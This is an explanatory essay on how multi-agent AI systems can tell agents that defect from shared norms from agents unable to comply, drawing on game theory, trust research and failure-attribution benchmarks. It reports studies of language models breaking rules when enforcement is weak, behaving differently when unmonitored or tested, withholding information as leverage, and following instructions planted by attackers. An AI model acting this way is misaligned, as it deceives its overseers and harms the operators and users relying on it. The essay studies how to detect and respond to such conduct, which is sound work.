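# How multi-agent AI systems should treat agents that will not follow shared norms and agents that cannot

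## What counts as defection, and what counts as inability?

In a multi-agent system, several agents, often belonging to different parties, act on a shared environment or on one another. Examples include self-driving cars on a road, trading programs in a market, and the agents that companies now build on language models. These language-model agents read instructions, call tools such as a search engine, and work through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it.

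Agents that share an environment usually need norms. A norm is a shared rule about what agents must, may or must not do, and agents are able to break it. Singh and Singh write in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* that norms are "not hard controls". If a database refuses to save an entry without a date, for example, the date requirement is not a norm, because agents cannot break it. According to Anagnou and Salge (2026) in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, social pressure and sanctions typically sustain norms. A sanction is a penalty or restriction imposed for a violation, such as a fine or a suspension, though Singh and Singh also count rewards as sanctions. Many systems also keep reputation scores, which summarize an agent's past conduct and which others use to decide how far to rely on it.

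A violation is any act or omission that breaks a norm, whatever its cause. Poor work is not automatically a violation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for judging chatbot transcripts, which requires for a violation that the chatbot clearly broke a norm and "not merely underperformed". An unjustified refusal of a harmless request can count as a violation.

An agent defects when it could comply with a norm but acts otherwise for some gain or goal. A violation comes from inability when the agent lacks the skill, knowledge, tools, resources or working condition needed to comply. Suppose agents from several operators write and maintain a shared knowledge base, and one of its norms is that every cited source must exist. Agent A has a search tool and could find real sources, but it defects by inventing them because well-referenced entries get promoted and looking things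 up is slow. Agent B is unable to comply because it has no search tool. It writes citations from what its language model retained from training, and some of them point to papers that don't exist. A reader who checks the two entries would find nonexistent sources in both and couldn't tell from this which agent had defected.

B could satisfy the norm by citing nothing, so ability has to mean being able to comply while doing the task at hand. Part of B's trouble is that someone gave it a task it cannot do properly. If B had good evidence that the references it recalled were unreliable and cited them anyway, its case would be closer to A's.

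### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of defection is a two-player game in which each player complies or defects without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other complies | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You comply** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player complies, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect, so you do better by defecting either way. The other player faces the same numbers, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves where no player can gain by changing only their own. A social dilemma is any situation with this structure, where the choice that benefits each member leaves the whole group worse off. Two agents like A that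 draw on each other's entries are in a social dilemma, because both would benefit from a reliable knowledge base, but each does better still by inventing sources while the other does the honest work.

Anagnou and Salge, drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, note that norms backed by sanctions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, which has several equilibria. Suppose that complying agents take 3 points from any defector they meet, without losing any themselves. Defecting against a complier now yields 2, which is less than the 3 for complying, so mutual compliance is stable. Mutual defection is also stable, because two defectors still get 1 each with nobody there to punish them, so the group could settle on either.

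All of this assumes that both players can choose either row of the table. B cannot choose "comply", and changing the payoffs in the other row will not make B able to.

### Ability and willingness

Ability and willingness are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The knowledge base supplies an example of each.

| | Able to comply | Unable to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Willing** | An agent that looks up each source and cites what it finds | Agent B, which has no search tool |
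| **Unwilling** | Agent A, which could search but invents sources to win promotion | An agent with no search tool that would go on inventing sources if it had one |

The bottom-right cell is the awkward one, since the agent's unwillingness makes no visible difference until someone gives it the tool.

Language models turn up in all four cells. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of the same model in a simulated organisation where each copy needed information that others held. Sharing cost nothing, and the instructions were to maximise the revenue of the whole group. To separate the two questions, they automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the model only had to answer them, so a shortfall pointed to unwillingness. When software answered all the requests, the model only had to ask and then finish its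 tasks, so a shortfall pointed to lack of competence. Results are percentages of what perfect play would achieve:

| Model | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests ability) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99% | 89% |
| OpenAI o3 | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 14% |

These models are old, and the scores themselves matter less than how much they vary. The o3 result also shows why the definition of defection says "gain or goal". Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, o3 gained nothing by withholding information, yet 39% of its private reasoning notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, as if it were bargaining.

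Defection and inability are probably harder to separate than the table suggests. Another model, o3-mini, answered 95% of requests when the copies made the requests themselves, and the group reached 50% of the ceiling. With automated requests, which came in every round for every missing piece, it fell to 17%. Yadav and colleagues classify this as a failure to cooperate, but a model that could not keep up with the volume of requests might produce much the same figure.

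Inability can also look like defection. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in teams, found that some agents announced a plan and then did not follow it. The paper lists this as a gap in capability, though in a person it would usually be taken as a sign of bad faith.

Research on trust distinguished willingness from ability long before language models existed. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. They trace it to three qualities of the other party that can vary independently: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to you) and integrity (holding to principles you find acceptable). Benevolence and integrity both bear on willingness. Ability is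 specific to a domain, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, wrote the idea as a product, for software agents as well as people:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will-do

Each factor is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. "Will-do" is the product of the belief that the agent intends to act and the belief that it will persist. "Opportunity" covers outside conditions, such as B's missing search tool. Suppose an observer rates A at 1.0 for opportunity, 0.9 for ability and 0.3 for will-do, and rates B at 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.27 for both agents.

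Someone deciding whether to rely on one particular citation may need to know only the 0.27. The economist Oliver Williamson argued on similar grounds that the concept of trust adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that what anyone can do about the number depends on the factors that make it up. Better infrastructure would raise the 0.3 for B but would not help with A, whose motivation needs to improve.

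### What "deliberate" can mean for a language model

A behavioural definition lets us call A's violation deliberate without taking a view on what goes on inside a language model. On this definition, a violation is deliberate if it varies with what the agent stands to gain or with whether anyone is watching. Anagnou and Salge treat incentives similarly. For them, an agent has a stake in something if its behaviour changes when that thing is under threat, whether or not the agent feels anything.

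Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this into a test. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would remove its reason for acting as it did. They told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and was asking about chewing aspirin. The model urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, so its first answer was partly intended to get the user help. In the knowledge base, the test would be to guarantee promotion to every entry. If A then stopped inventing sources, it had been inventing them to get its entries promoted. The guarantee would not improve B's citations.

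It is easy to find current models whose compliance varies with what they stand to gain by breaking a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant under a rule that required suppliers with an environmental certificate. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the rest. When the rule was phrased as a command with no mention of a penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Compliance fell to 34% when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, and returned to 100% under strong enforcement. Each condition had at most 25 usable runs, so the individual figures are rough, but a drop of 66 points is too large to be explained by the small samples. The task and the supplier list stayed the same throughout, which rules out inability. The models are also unlikely to have been unaware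 of the rule, since their reasoning mentioned it in 96% of violations across all twelve.

In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) call the second kind of variation, in which compliance depends on observation, conditional compliance. Their example is an email agent that must never disclose private messages. It forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards a few to get a stalled negotiation moving once the review stops. The evidence for this in real models is uneven. Work surveyed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows that recognising a test can change how a model behaves, but the size and even the direction of the effect differ between models, and in some any effect is small.

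Whether an agent's violations vary with the penalty or with monitoring does not settle whether it is defecting or unable to comply. An agent that tries harder when more is at stake will break fewer rules as the stakes rise, and its violations at low stakes may reflect carelessness more than calculation. Another agent may break a rule whatever the penalty, watched or not, and still be able to comply.

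### Cases that fit neither pole

Some violations are hard to classify as either defection or inability. An agent may have every skill and tool it needs but not know that the norm exists. By the definition above this is inability, because the agent lacks knowledge, though telling it about the norm may be enough to fix the problem. It can be harder to tell whether an agent was ignorant of the facts. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it, the model refused. Ward and colleagues leave two explanations open. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was the first time, or it may have recognised it and refused later because the explicit mention changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

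Norms can also conflict. Singh and Singh give the example of a self-driving car that crosses a solid line to avoid a collision. The car could have stayed in its lane, but it was right to cross. A violation can also be attractive without being legitimate. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated societies of language-model characters, has each character rate the benefit of breaking a rule and then judge separately whether the situation justifies it, including whether a smaller violation would be enough. Deployed models may not make this distinction well. When Okamoto and colleagues had an employee cite a deadline, with the certificate rule phrased as information and a small fine attached, compliance fell to 9% or below in all twelve models. An agent that breaks one party's rule to satisfy another party's request is able to follow the rule, but it is also, in a sense, being obedient.

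A malfunction is a temporary inability. An agent whose search tool is down for the afternoon resembles B until the tool works again, after which it resembles a reliable contributor.

Hijacked agents are harder to classify. Language-model agents read web pages, emails and messages from other agents, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text. For example, a reliable agent might follow a hidden instruction on a web page to cite a fictitious report. The agent had the means to comply with the shared norms, and its conduct served a goal, but the goal was the attacker's. Judged by behaviour alone, the agent is a defector for as long as it follows the planted instructions.

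The last case is an agent whose training unintentionally left it disposed to break rules. In the video game CoinRun, which Ward and colleagues discuss, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. The agent became skilled at the wrong goal: it learned to run to the end of the level, and it kept running when they put the coin directly in front of it. Fine-tuning on unrelated material can also leave a model inclined to break rules. Baum and colleagues argue that the problem lies in reinforcement learning itself, the kind of training that scores a model's behaviour and strengthens what scores well. Because training can only score behaviour that it observes, an agent that always complies and an agent that complies only when someone might notice can earn identical scores on every example. They consider it unsettled which of the two training actually produces.

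Such an agent can comply but breaks the norm to pursue a goal, so its violations are defection even though no person chose them. Agent A may well be one, even if its operator never wanted it to invent sources. The operator would only have had to reward A for promoted entries without checking how A got them.

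## Why should the response depend on the cause?

An invented reference misleads readers just as badly whether agent A invented it to gain promotion or agent B invented it because it had no search tool. The case for treating the agents differently is that they need different remedies to prevent a repeat. A fine might stop A from inventing sources, but it would not help B find real ones. B needs a search tool, which A already has.

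### When a sanction deters

Deterrence means preventing violations by making agents expect a cost that outweighs the gain. Suppose an agent gains g from a violation, someone detects the violation with probability p, and the sanction then costs the agent s. The expected cost of the violation is p × s, so the sanction deters if

p × s > g

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker built an economic theory of crime on the idea that a sanction deters when its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If promotion is worth 10 points to agent A and reviewers check one entry in five, the sanction has to exceed 50 points, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If they check every second entry, it has to exceed only 20. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as this condition predicts and complied far less often when enforcement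 was weak.

The condition assumes that the agent can act on the comparison. Suppose 40% of B's entries contain an invented reference whatever the sanction. If one entry in five is checked and the sanction is 60 points, B loses 0.2 × 0.4 × 60 = 4.8 points per entry on average. Raising the sanction to 600 points increases the average loss to 48 points per entry, but 40% of B's entries still contain an invented reference.

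B's operator might respond by buying a search tool or taking B off the task. In that case the sanction works because it reaches someone who can do something about the problem, and telling the operator that B needs a search tool might have worked as well. If B stops contributing, the knowledge base also loses the 60% of B's entries that were fine.

Many agents fall somewhere between A and B. An agent C might have a search tool but sometimes misread the results, so that 10% of its entries contain an invented reference. Double-checking would halve that rate to 5% but take one point of effort per entry. If one entry in five is checked and each invented reference found brings a sanction of s points, double-checking reduces C's expected sanction by 0.2 × 0.05 × s, or 0.01s, per entry. This exceeds the effort only when s is above 100 points. The remaining 5% would persist however large the sanction.

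### Helping or excluding when the cause is uncertain

A system often has to respond before it knows the cause. Suppose it can either exclude an agent that has broken a norm or give it assistance, which means anything that makes compliance possible, such as a tool or an easier task. The values below are illustrative:

| | The agent is a defector | The agent is unable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exclude it** | 0 | −20 |
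| **Help it** | −30 | +10 |

Excluding an unable agent loses the work it could have done with help. Helping a defector wastes the help and leaves the agent in a position to do more damage. If d is the probability that the agent defected, the expected values are:

help: −30d + 10(1 − d) = 10 − 40d

exclude: 0d − 20(1 − d) = −20 + 20d

Helping is better when 10 − 40d is greater than −20 + 20d, so when d is below 0.5. If helping a defector results in a loss of 90 instead of 30, the expected payoff from helping becomes 10 − 100d and the threshold drops to 0.25.

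The threshold for excluding an agent depends only on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Wrongly excluding an unable agent loses 30 points compared with helping it. Wrongly helping a defector loses 30 points in the first version and 90 in the second. The threshold is the loss from wrong exclusion divided by the sum of both losses, which is 30/60 (0.5) in the first version and 30/120 (0.25) in the second. Someone who puts the probability of defection at 0.3 should therefore help an agent that formats references and might well exclude one that can make payments, even if the evidence about their motives is the same.

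A third option is to quarantine the agent, which means temporarily reducing its influence while someone examines or repairs the fault. If quarantine loses 5 points whatever the cause, it is the best choice when d is between 0.375 and 0.75.

The table treats each case in isolation, which probably makes help look too attractive. If A sees that agents caught inventing sources receive free tools and no sanction, it has more reason to keep inventing them, and other agents may start doing the same. A fuller calculation would count that effect against helping a defector.

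### Accidental defection in repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly can sanction each other by changing how they play. The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which complies in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, but it copes badly with accidents, which game theorists call noise. Here two tit-for-tat players meet, and the second defects by accident in round 2:

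| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | complies | complies | 3, 3 |
| 2 | complies | defects by accident | 0, 5 |
| 3 | defects | complies | 5, 0 |
| 4 | complies | defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | defects | complies | 5, 0 |

Each player keeps punishing the other for the last punishment, so both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation, or it may leave both players defecting every round and earning 1 point each.

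*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula for the long-run average payoff of two players who follow tit-for-tat almost perfectly. The average depends on the ratio between two kinds of error: defecting when the strategy calls for compliance, and complying when it calls for retaliation. If both are equally common, each player averages 2.25, however rare the errors are. If mistaken defection is nine times as common as mistaken compliance, the average falls to 1.29, and it approaches 1 as mistaken compliance disappears. Agents with faulty tools would therefore tend to get low averages, because a broken search tool will often stop an agent from complying but will rarely make it comply when it meant to retaliate.

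One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit-for-tat always complies after the other player complies, and after a defection it still complies with some probability f. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit the strategy to Molander, and to Nowak and Sigmund, who rediscovered it in 1992. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a complier, R for mutual compliance, P for mutual defection and S for complying against a defector. The formula for f is the smaller of two numbers:

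f = min{ (2R − S − T) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P) }

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two numbers are 1/3 and 1/2, so the strategy forgives one defection in three.

Both numbers are limits on how forgiving a player can be before its opponent gains by defecting. A player who defects once and then complies again gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − f, and loses 3 points if that happens. Defecting brings no net gain if (1 − f) × 3 is at least 2, which gives f ≤ 1/3. This is the deterrence condition again, with the chance of retaliation in place of the chance of detection. The second limit applies to players who defect in every round. They average 1 + 4f points against a generous player, which is more than the 3 points for mutual compliance once f exceeds 1/2.

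When two generous players each forgive a third of defections (f = 1/3), an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. Nowak and Sigmund tested the idea in a simulation where strategies with higher payoffs spread, starting with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. Strategies that nearly always defected did well at first. The strategy close to tit-for-tat then overtook them, and the one closest to forgiving a third of defections eventually replaced it.

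Another remedy is contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player that defects by accident accepts the retaliation and does not hit back. In the table above, a contrite player 2 would comply in round 4 despite the defection it suffered in round 3, which would end the feud. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrition restored cooperation even faster among players that had. But contrition requires the player to know that it defected and to be able to comply in the next round. B can do neither if it mistakes its invented references for real ones.

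A strategy's response can also depend on whether a defection fits the other player's record. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) takes this idea from a British officer's story about the trenches. When a German salvo interrupted an informal truce, a German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

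Au and Nau's program learns rules that describe how the other player behaves. If a move breaks one of these rules, the program acts for a few rounds as though the rule still held, and drops the rule only if the deviation persists. In a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, where each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, the program's best version finished third. The two entries above it had teams of helper programs that sacrificed their own scores. The program lost a few points by waiting whenever the other player really had started defecting, but Au and Nau thought this worthwhile because mutual defection was so hard to escape.

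How patient a player should be depends on why its partners defect. *The Evolution of Reciprocity* (André, 2010) contrasts permanent defectors with players that defect once and then play tit-for-tat. Over a long game with the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat averages 1 against a permanent defector, while always complying averages 0. Against a one-time defector, tit-for-tat leads the two players to retaliate in alternate rounds and averages 2.5, while always complying averages 3. Tit-for-tat therefore does better only if more than a third of the players that open with a defection are permanent defectors.

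None of these strategies does much about lasting inability, because they treat accidents as isolated events after which the other player can comply again. Against an agent that can never comply, generous tit-for-tat keeps complying a third of the time and averages 0.67 points per round, when it could get 1 by always defecting. A player that can only comply or defect also cannot repair its partner.

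### When agents that cannot cooperate stabilise cooperation

Evolutionary biologists use the term "phenotypic defectors" for individuals that have a cooperative strategy but cannot carry it out, for example because they lack resources. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999) argued in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, a letter to *Nature*, that the presence of such individuals can make cooperation more stable. Sherratt and Roberts (2001) reached a similar conclusion for partners who interact repeatedly.

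In a population where everyone helps, some members may discriminate, helping only those who have helped others, while the rest help everyone. Without defectors, the two strategies lead to the same behavior, so natural selection doesn't favor the discriminators, and their numbers can fall by chance. Once most members help unconditionally, a defector can receive help from nearly everyone without giving any, and defection spreads. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar cycle for pairs of players, in which tit-for-tat replaces constant defection, unconditional cooperation replaces tit-for-tat, and defectors then return.

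Phenotypic defectors, which can never help, interrupt the cycle by giving discriminators a steady advantage. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and a tenth of the population are phenotypic defectors, a discriminator saves an average of 0.1 points per encounter by refusing to help them. This small advantage keeps discriminators in the population, so they can refuse any deliberate defectors that appear.

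The benefit comes from refusing help to individuals that did nothing wrong. Discriminators in these models cannot tell a phenotypic defector, one that is unable to cooperate, from a deliberate one, and the mechanism works because they treat both as defectors. So the mechanism is not a reason to help agents like B. If anything, a population that repaired all its unable members would lose the protection.

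The effect of agents that cannot cooperate also depends on whether agents choose their partners. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) simulated 10,000 individuals in groups of 100, each with a score showing whether it had last helped or refused. With randomly assigned partners, cooperation rose and fell in cycles and averaged 52%. When Roberts prevented 10% of each generation from cooperating, whatever their strategy, cooperation settled at a moderately high level. Letting individuals choose whom to help instead raised cooperation far more, to 96%. Adding individuals that could not cooperate then lowered it to 81%.

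Agents on an open network can often choose their partners, so the last two figures are more relevant to them. A designer worried about a population becoming too trusting could also test it with planted violations, without keeping real agents broken.

Deliberate defectors may play a similar protective role. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) describes a model in which defectors coexist with cooperators and keep other free-riders out by competing with them. But punishment helps sustain cooperation in that model, so the finding is not a reason to leave defectors unpunished.

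### Do people punish intentions or outcomes?

*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reports experiments on noise in repeated games between people who care about motives. The paper's example of noise is someone who cannot answer an email because the local network is down. Noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner played strict tit-for-tat, but a more generous partner could counteract the damage.

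Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended, so they could not tell an accident from a betrayal. In the treatments where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies let a first defection pass without retaliating, and many of them returned to cooperation after punishing.

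Three years later, in *It's the Thought That Counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber kept the noise but also showed players their partner's intended move. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise, and most players responded only to the intention. But when cooperation paid well, some players overlooked attempted defections that noise had turned into cooperation. Some also punished defections they could see were accidental when cooperation paid poorly.

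Together, the two experiments suggest that knowing the cause helps a good deal, since it removed most of the damage that accidents did. But the players were given this information and could rely on it completely, while the operator of a shared knowledge base has no display that shows what A intended.

### The case for ignoring the cause

Finding out why an agent broke a norm takes time and money, and the earlier table of values shows the most that the answer can be worth. When d is 0.5, helping and excluding both have an expected value of −10. A system that always knew the cause would get 0 from excluding defectors and +10 from helping unable agents, an average of 5, so perfect knowledge is worth at most 15 points. When d is 0.1 it is worth only 3, because helping is already right nine times out of ten. An inquiry that takes 5 points' worth of time and money is worthwhile only if d is between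 about 0.17 and 0.83, and a fallible inquiry is worth less than a perfect one. For a single bad citation, it may be better to delete the entry without investigating.

Agents that can choose their partners may have even less need to know why another agent broke a norm. One alternative to a plain record of acts is standing, which does not count a refusal to help against an agent if the other party had itself defected. *A tale of two defectors* shows that standing can sustain cooperation among strangers when errors occur, while a plain record cannot. When partners were random, Roberts found 85% cooperation under standing and 52% under a plain record. When individuals could choose whom to help, both systems reached 96%. Standing depends only on whether a refusal was justified, so the comparison does not directly test the value of knowing whether an agent was able to help. Still, it suggests that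 background information about a violation matters less to agents that can easily change partners.

André's theory of reciprocity supports the same conclusion. He argues that people's payoffs change over time, and that they mostly defect when cooperation takes more from them than it returns, because the threat of retaliation deters everyone else. In his model, each player whose own situation favours cooperation repeats the partner's last move. The player stops cooperating when the partner does and resumes when the partner resumes, without needing to know why the partner stopped. This works because the partner's situation changes by itself, whereas B's will change only if somebody provides a search tool.

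Treating inability more leniently also gives defectors a reason to plead it. If half of all false pleas succeed, pleading inability halves a defector's expected sanction, so the sanction s has to double to deter the same violation.

A uniform response is also easier to predict. A can compare p × s with g only if it knows s, and it does not know s if the sanction depends on what an investigator later concludes about its motives. Au and Nau similarly note that tit-for-tat's clear behaviour lets other players predict how it will respond. Uniform treatment may also reassure operators who suspect that a rival's agents get the benefit of the doubt more often than their own.

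These arguments are strongest where violations are small and replacements plentiful, and weaker where an agent is hard to replace and easy to repair. In Roberts's simulations, nobody could repair a phenotypic defector, so refusing to help one gave up no chance of fixing it. But suppose B is the only contributor that can read Hungarian medical journals and a search tool costs next to nothing. A policy of excluding every agent that invents a reference would be predictable, but it would remove the only reader of those journals when the tool might have stopped B from inventing references.

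A system can also use the cause for some decisions and ignore it for others. It can delete an invented reference without knowing why it is there, and it could base the penalty on the act alone. But A and B need different answers when the system decides whether to give each agent a search tool or let it keep contributing.

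## How can a system tell unwilling agents from unable ones?

The most useful evidence comes from changing one thing about an agent's situation, such as its tools, reward or monitoring, and checking whether its violations change. Any of these tests can mislead, so a system usually has to act on a probability that the agent chose to break the norm. When several agents work on the same task, the system also has to identify which of them broke the norm before it can test why.

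### Finding the agent at fault

Suppose one agent plans a knowledge base entry, another collects the references, a third writes the text and a fourth checks it. If the finished entry cites a paper that doesn't exist, the mistake could have entered at any stage. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that language-model agents can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may only appear many steps later.

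*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 logs of agent teams that failed to answer a question. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the decisive error in each log, which is the earliest step where correcting the agent's action would have let the team succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best method based on language models identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

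Later tools are more accurate. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had a model trace how errors spread from step to step and then judge which correction would have made the task succeed.

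Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that failures are hard to attribute partly because the logs are incomplete. The Who&When benchmark records what each agent wrote but leaves out the instructions and messages it was responding to, and they found that this omission makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark has 220 failures with complete records.

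| | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing on Who&When | 12–29% | 4–19% |
| Best method in Zhang and colleagues | 54% | 14% |
| Recent models in Zheng and colleagues | 57–82% | 25–52% |
| Error tracing in Liao and colleagues | 67–74% | 33–50% |
| Complete records in Chen and colleagues (different benchmark) | 66% | 30% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and background information from their records, accuracy at finding the right step fell from 30% to 17%. Some of the remaining errors may come from how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, and it found the right step in 48% of the shorter logs. The model's own answers were right in at most 14% of them.

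Which agent is at fault also depends on the rule used to assign blame. Under the Who&When rule, the agent that supplied the invented reference is responsible, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker if its job was to catch such errors, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark for such ambiguous cases, with the annotators' reasons for each attribution.

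Attribution can be nearly perfect in a much simpler setting. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulates agents that learn by trial and error to draw on a shared resource, where taking too much counts as a violation. The software estimates which earlier actions influenced a violation and divides the blame according to how much difference each agent's influence made. In one test, 10% of the agents were Byzantine, a distributed computing term for components that may deviate from their instructions in any way, through malice or malfunction. The agent the software ranked as most to blame was the correct one 97% of the time.

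That figure leaves out cases where the software produced no score. The software also took a median of 71 steps to raise an alarm across all runs with Byzantine agents. Alqithami has not yet tested the method against agents that forge evidence of who influenced whom, and warns that heavier penalties risk punishing honest but noisy agents.

### Why finding the agent does not explain the failure

None of these figures measures how well a tool can tell defection from inability. The decisive-error test compares what the agent did with a correct action. The references invented by A and B would both count as decisive errors, because a real reference would have fixed either entry. To learn whether the agent could have supplied a real reference, an investigator has to keep the agent the same and change its tools or its rewards.

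Classifying a failure also doesn't show whether the agent was unwilling or unable. The best-known classification is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faulty system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST is based on 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks.

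The modes describe behaviour, not motive. One of them is "disobey task specification", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) explains as ignoring explicit task instructions. An annotator could apply that label to both A and B. Another is task derailment, where an agent drifts from its goal. *LumiMAS* (2025) links it both to hallucination, where a model makes things up, and to instructions planted by an attacker.

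*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that act for different people or organisations and keep private information. In that setting, an act that loyally serves one party can be a failure for another.

Tools are also much worse at identifying the failure mode than at identifying the faulty agent. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do both and measured its performance with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 86 for finding faulty agents and 38 for identifying failure modes. On Who&When, without further training, the scores fell to 45 and 7.

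### Random and systematic errors

One clue to the cause is whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. Variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

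Suppose two agents each write the same ten entries many times, and both invent a reference in 20% of their attempts. The first does so at that rate on every entry, while the second always does so on two entries and never on the other eight. If a violation counts as 1 and compliance as 0, an agent with violation rate p on an entry has a bias² of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). For the first agent these are 0.04 and 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of its error, while the second agent's error is all bias.

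The second agent's record suggests that something about those two entries causes the violations. They might be the only two that are up for promotion, or they might rely on journals that the agent's search tool doesn't cover. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, but a missing tool can produce equally consistent errors. Random errors don't rule out defection either, since an agent might cheat on a random fifth of its entries to avoid attention.

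The results help show what ordinary failure looks like. In the 2025 models tested, errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger models in one family made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models. Erratic failures on long, hard tasks are therefore weak evidence of defection, and a consistent violation on an easy task deserves more suspicion.

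Averaging several answers reduced variance without affecting bias, which suggests an easy check. If an agent's violation is absent from the most common result of five attempts at the task, the error was probably random. The check requires an agreed target, so it would be hard to apply to a norm such as "be fair" that reviewers interpret differently.

### Whether violations follow the agent's gain

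Suppose an agent that settles bills makes 12 rounding errors, all in its operator's favour. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. But a program that always rounds up would produce the same record without any motive.

A better test changes the gain and keeps the task the same, as Okamoto and colleagues did when they varied the strength of enforcement in their purchasing experiment. Ordinary records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because gain and difficulty often rise together. If the knowledge base promotes entries with many references, B will have more invented references in promoted entries because it had more chances to get one wrong. Comparing entries with the same length and number of references would remove some of this effect.

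The test can also miss defectors, because an investigator has to know the agent's goals to apply it. A search for violations that benefited the agent would have missed the o3 copies, which withheld information but gained nothing by it.

### Whether violations stop under observation

A defector that hopes to escape a sanction should break fewer rules when someone is watching, while B lacks its search tool whether or not anyone is watching. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats the wish to hide a violation as typical of agents that put their own gain first, and contrasts them with agents that want an audience, such as protesters.

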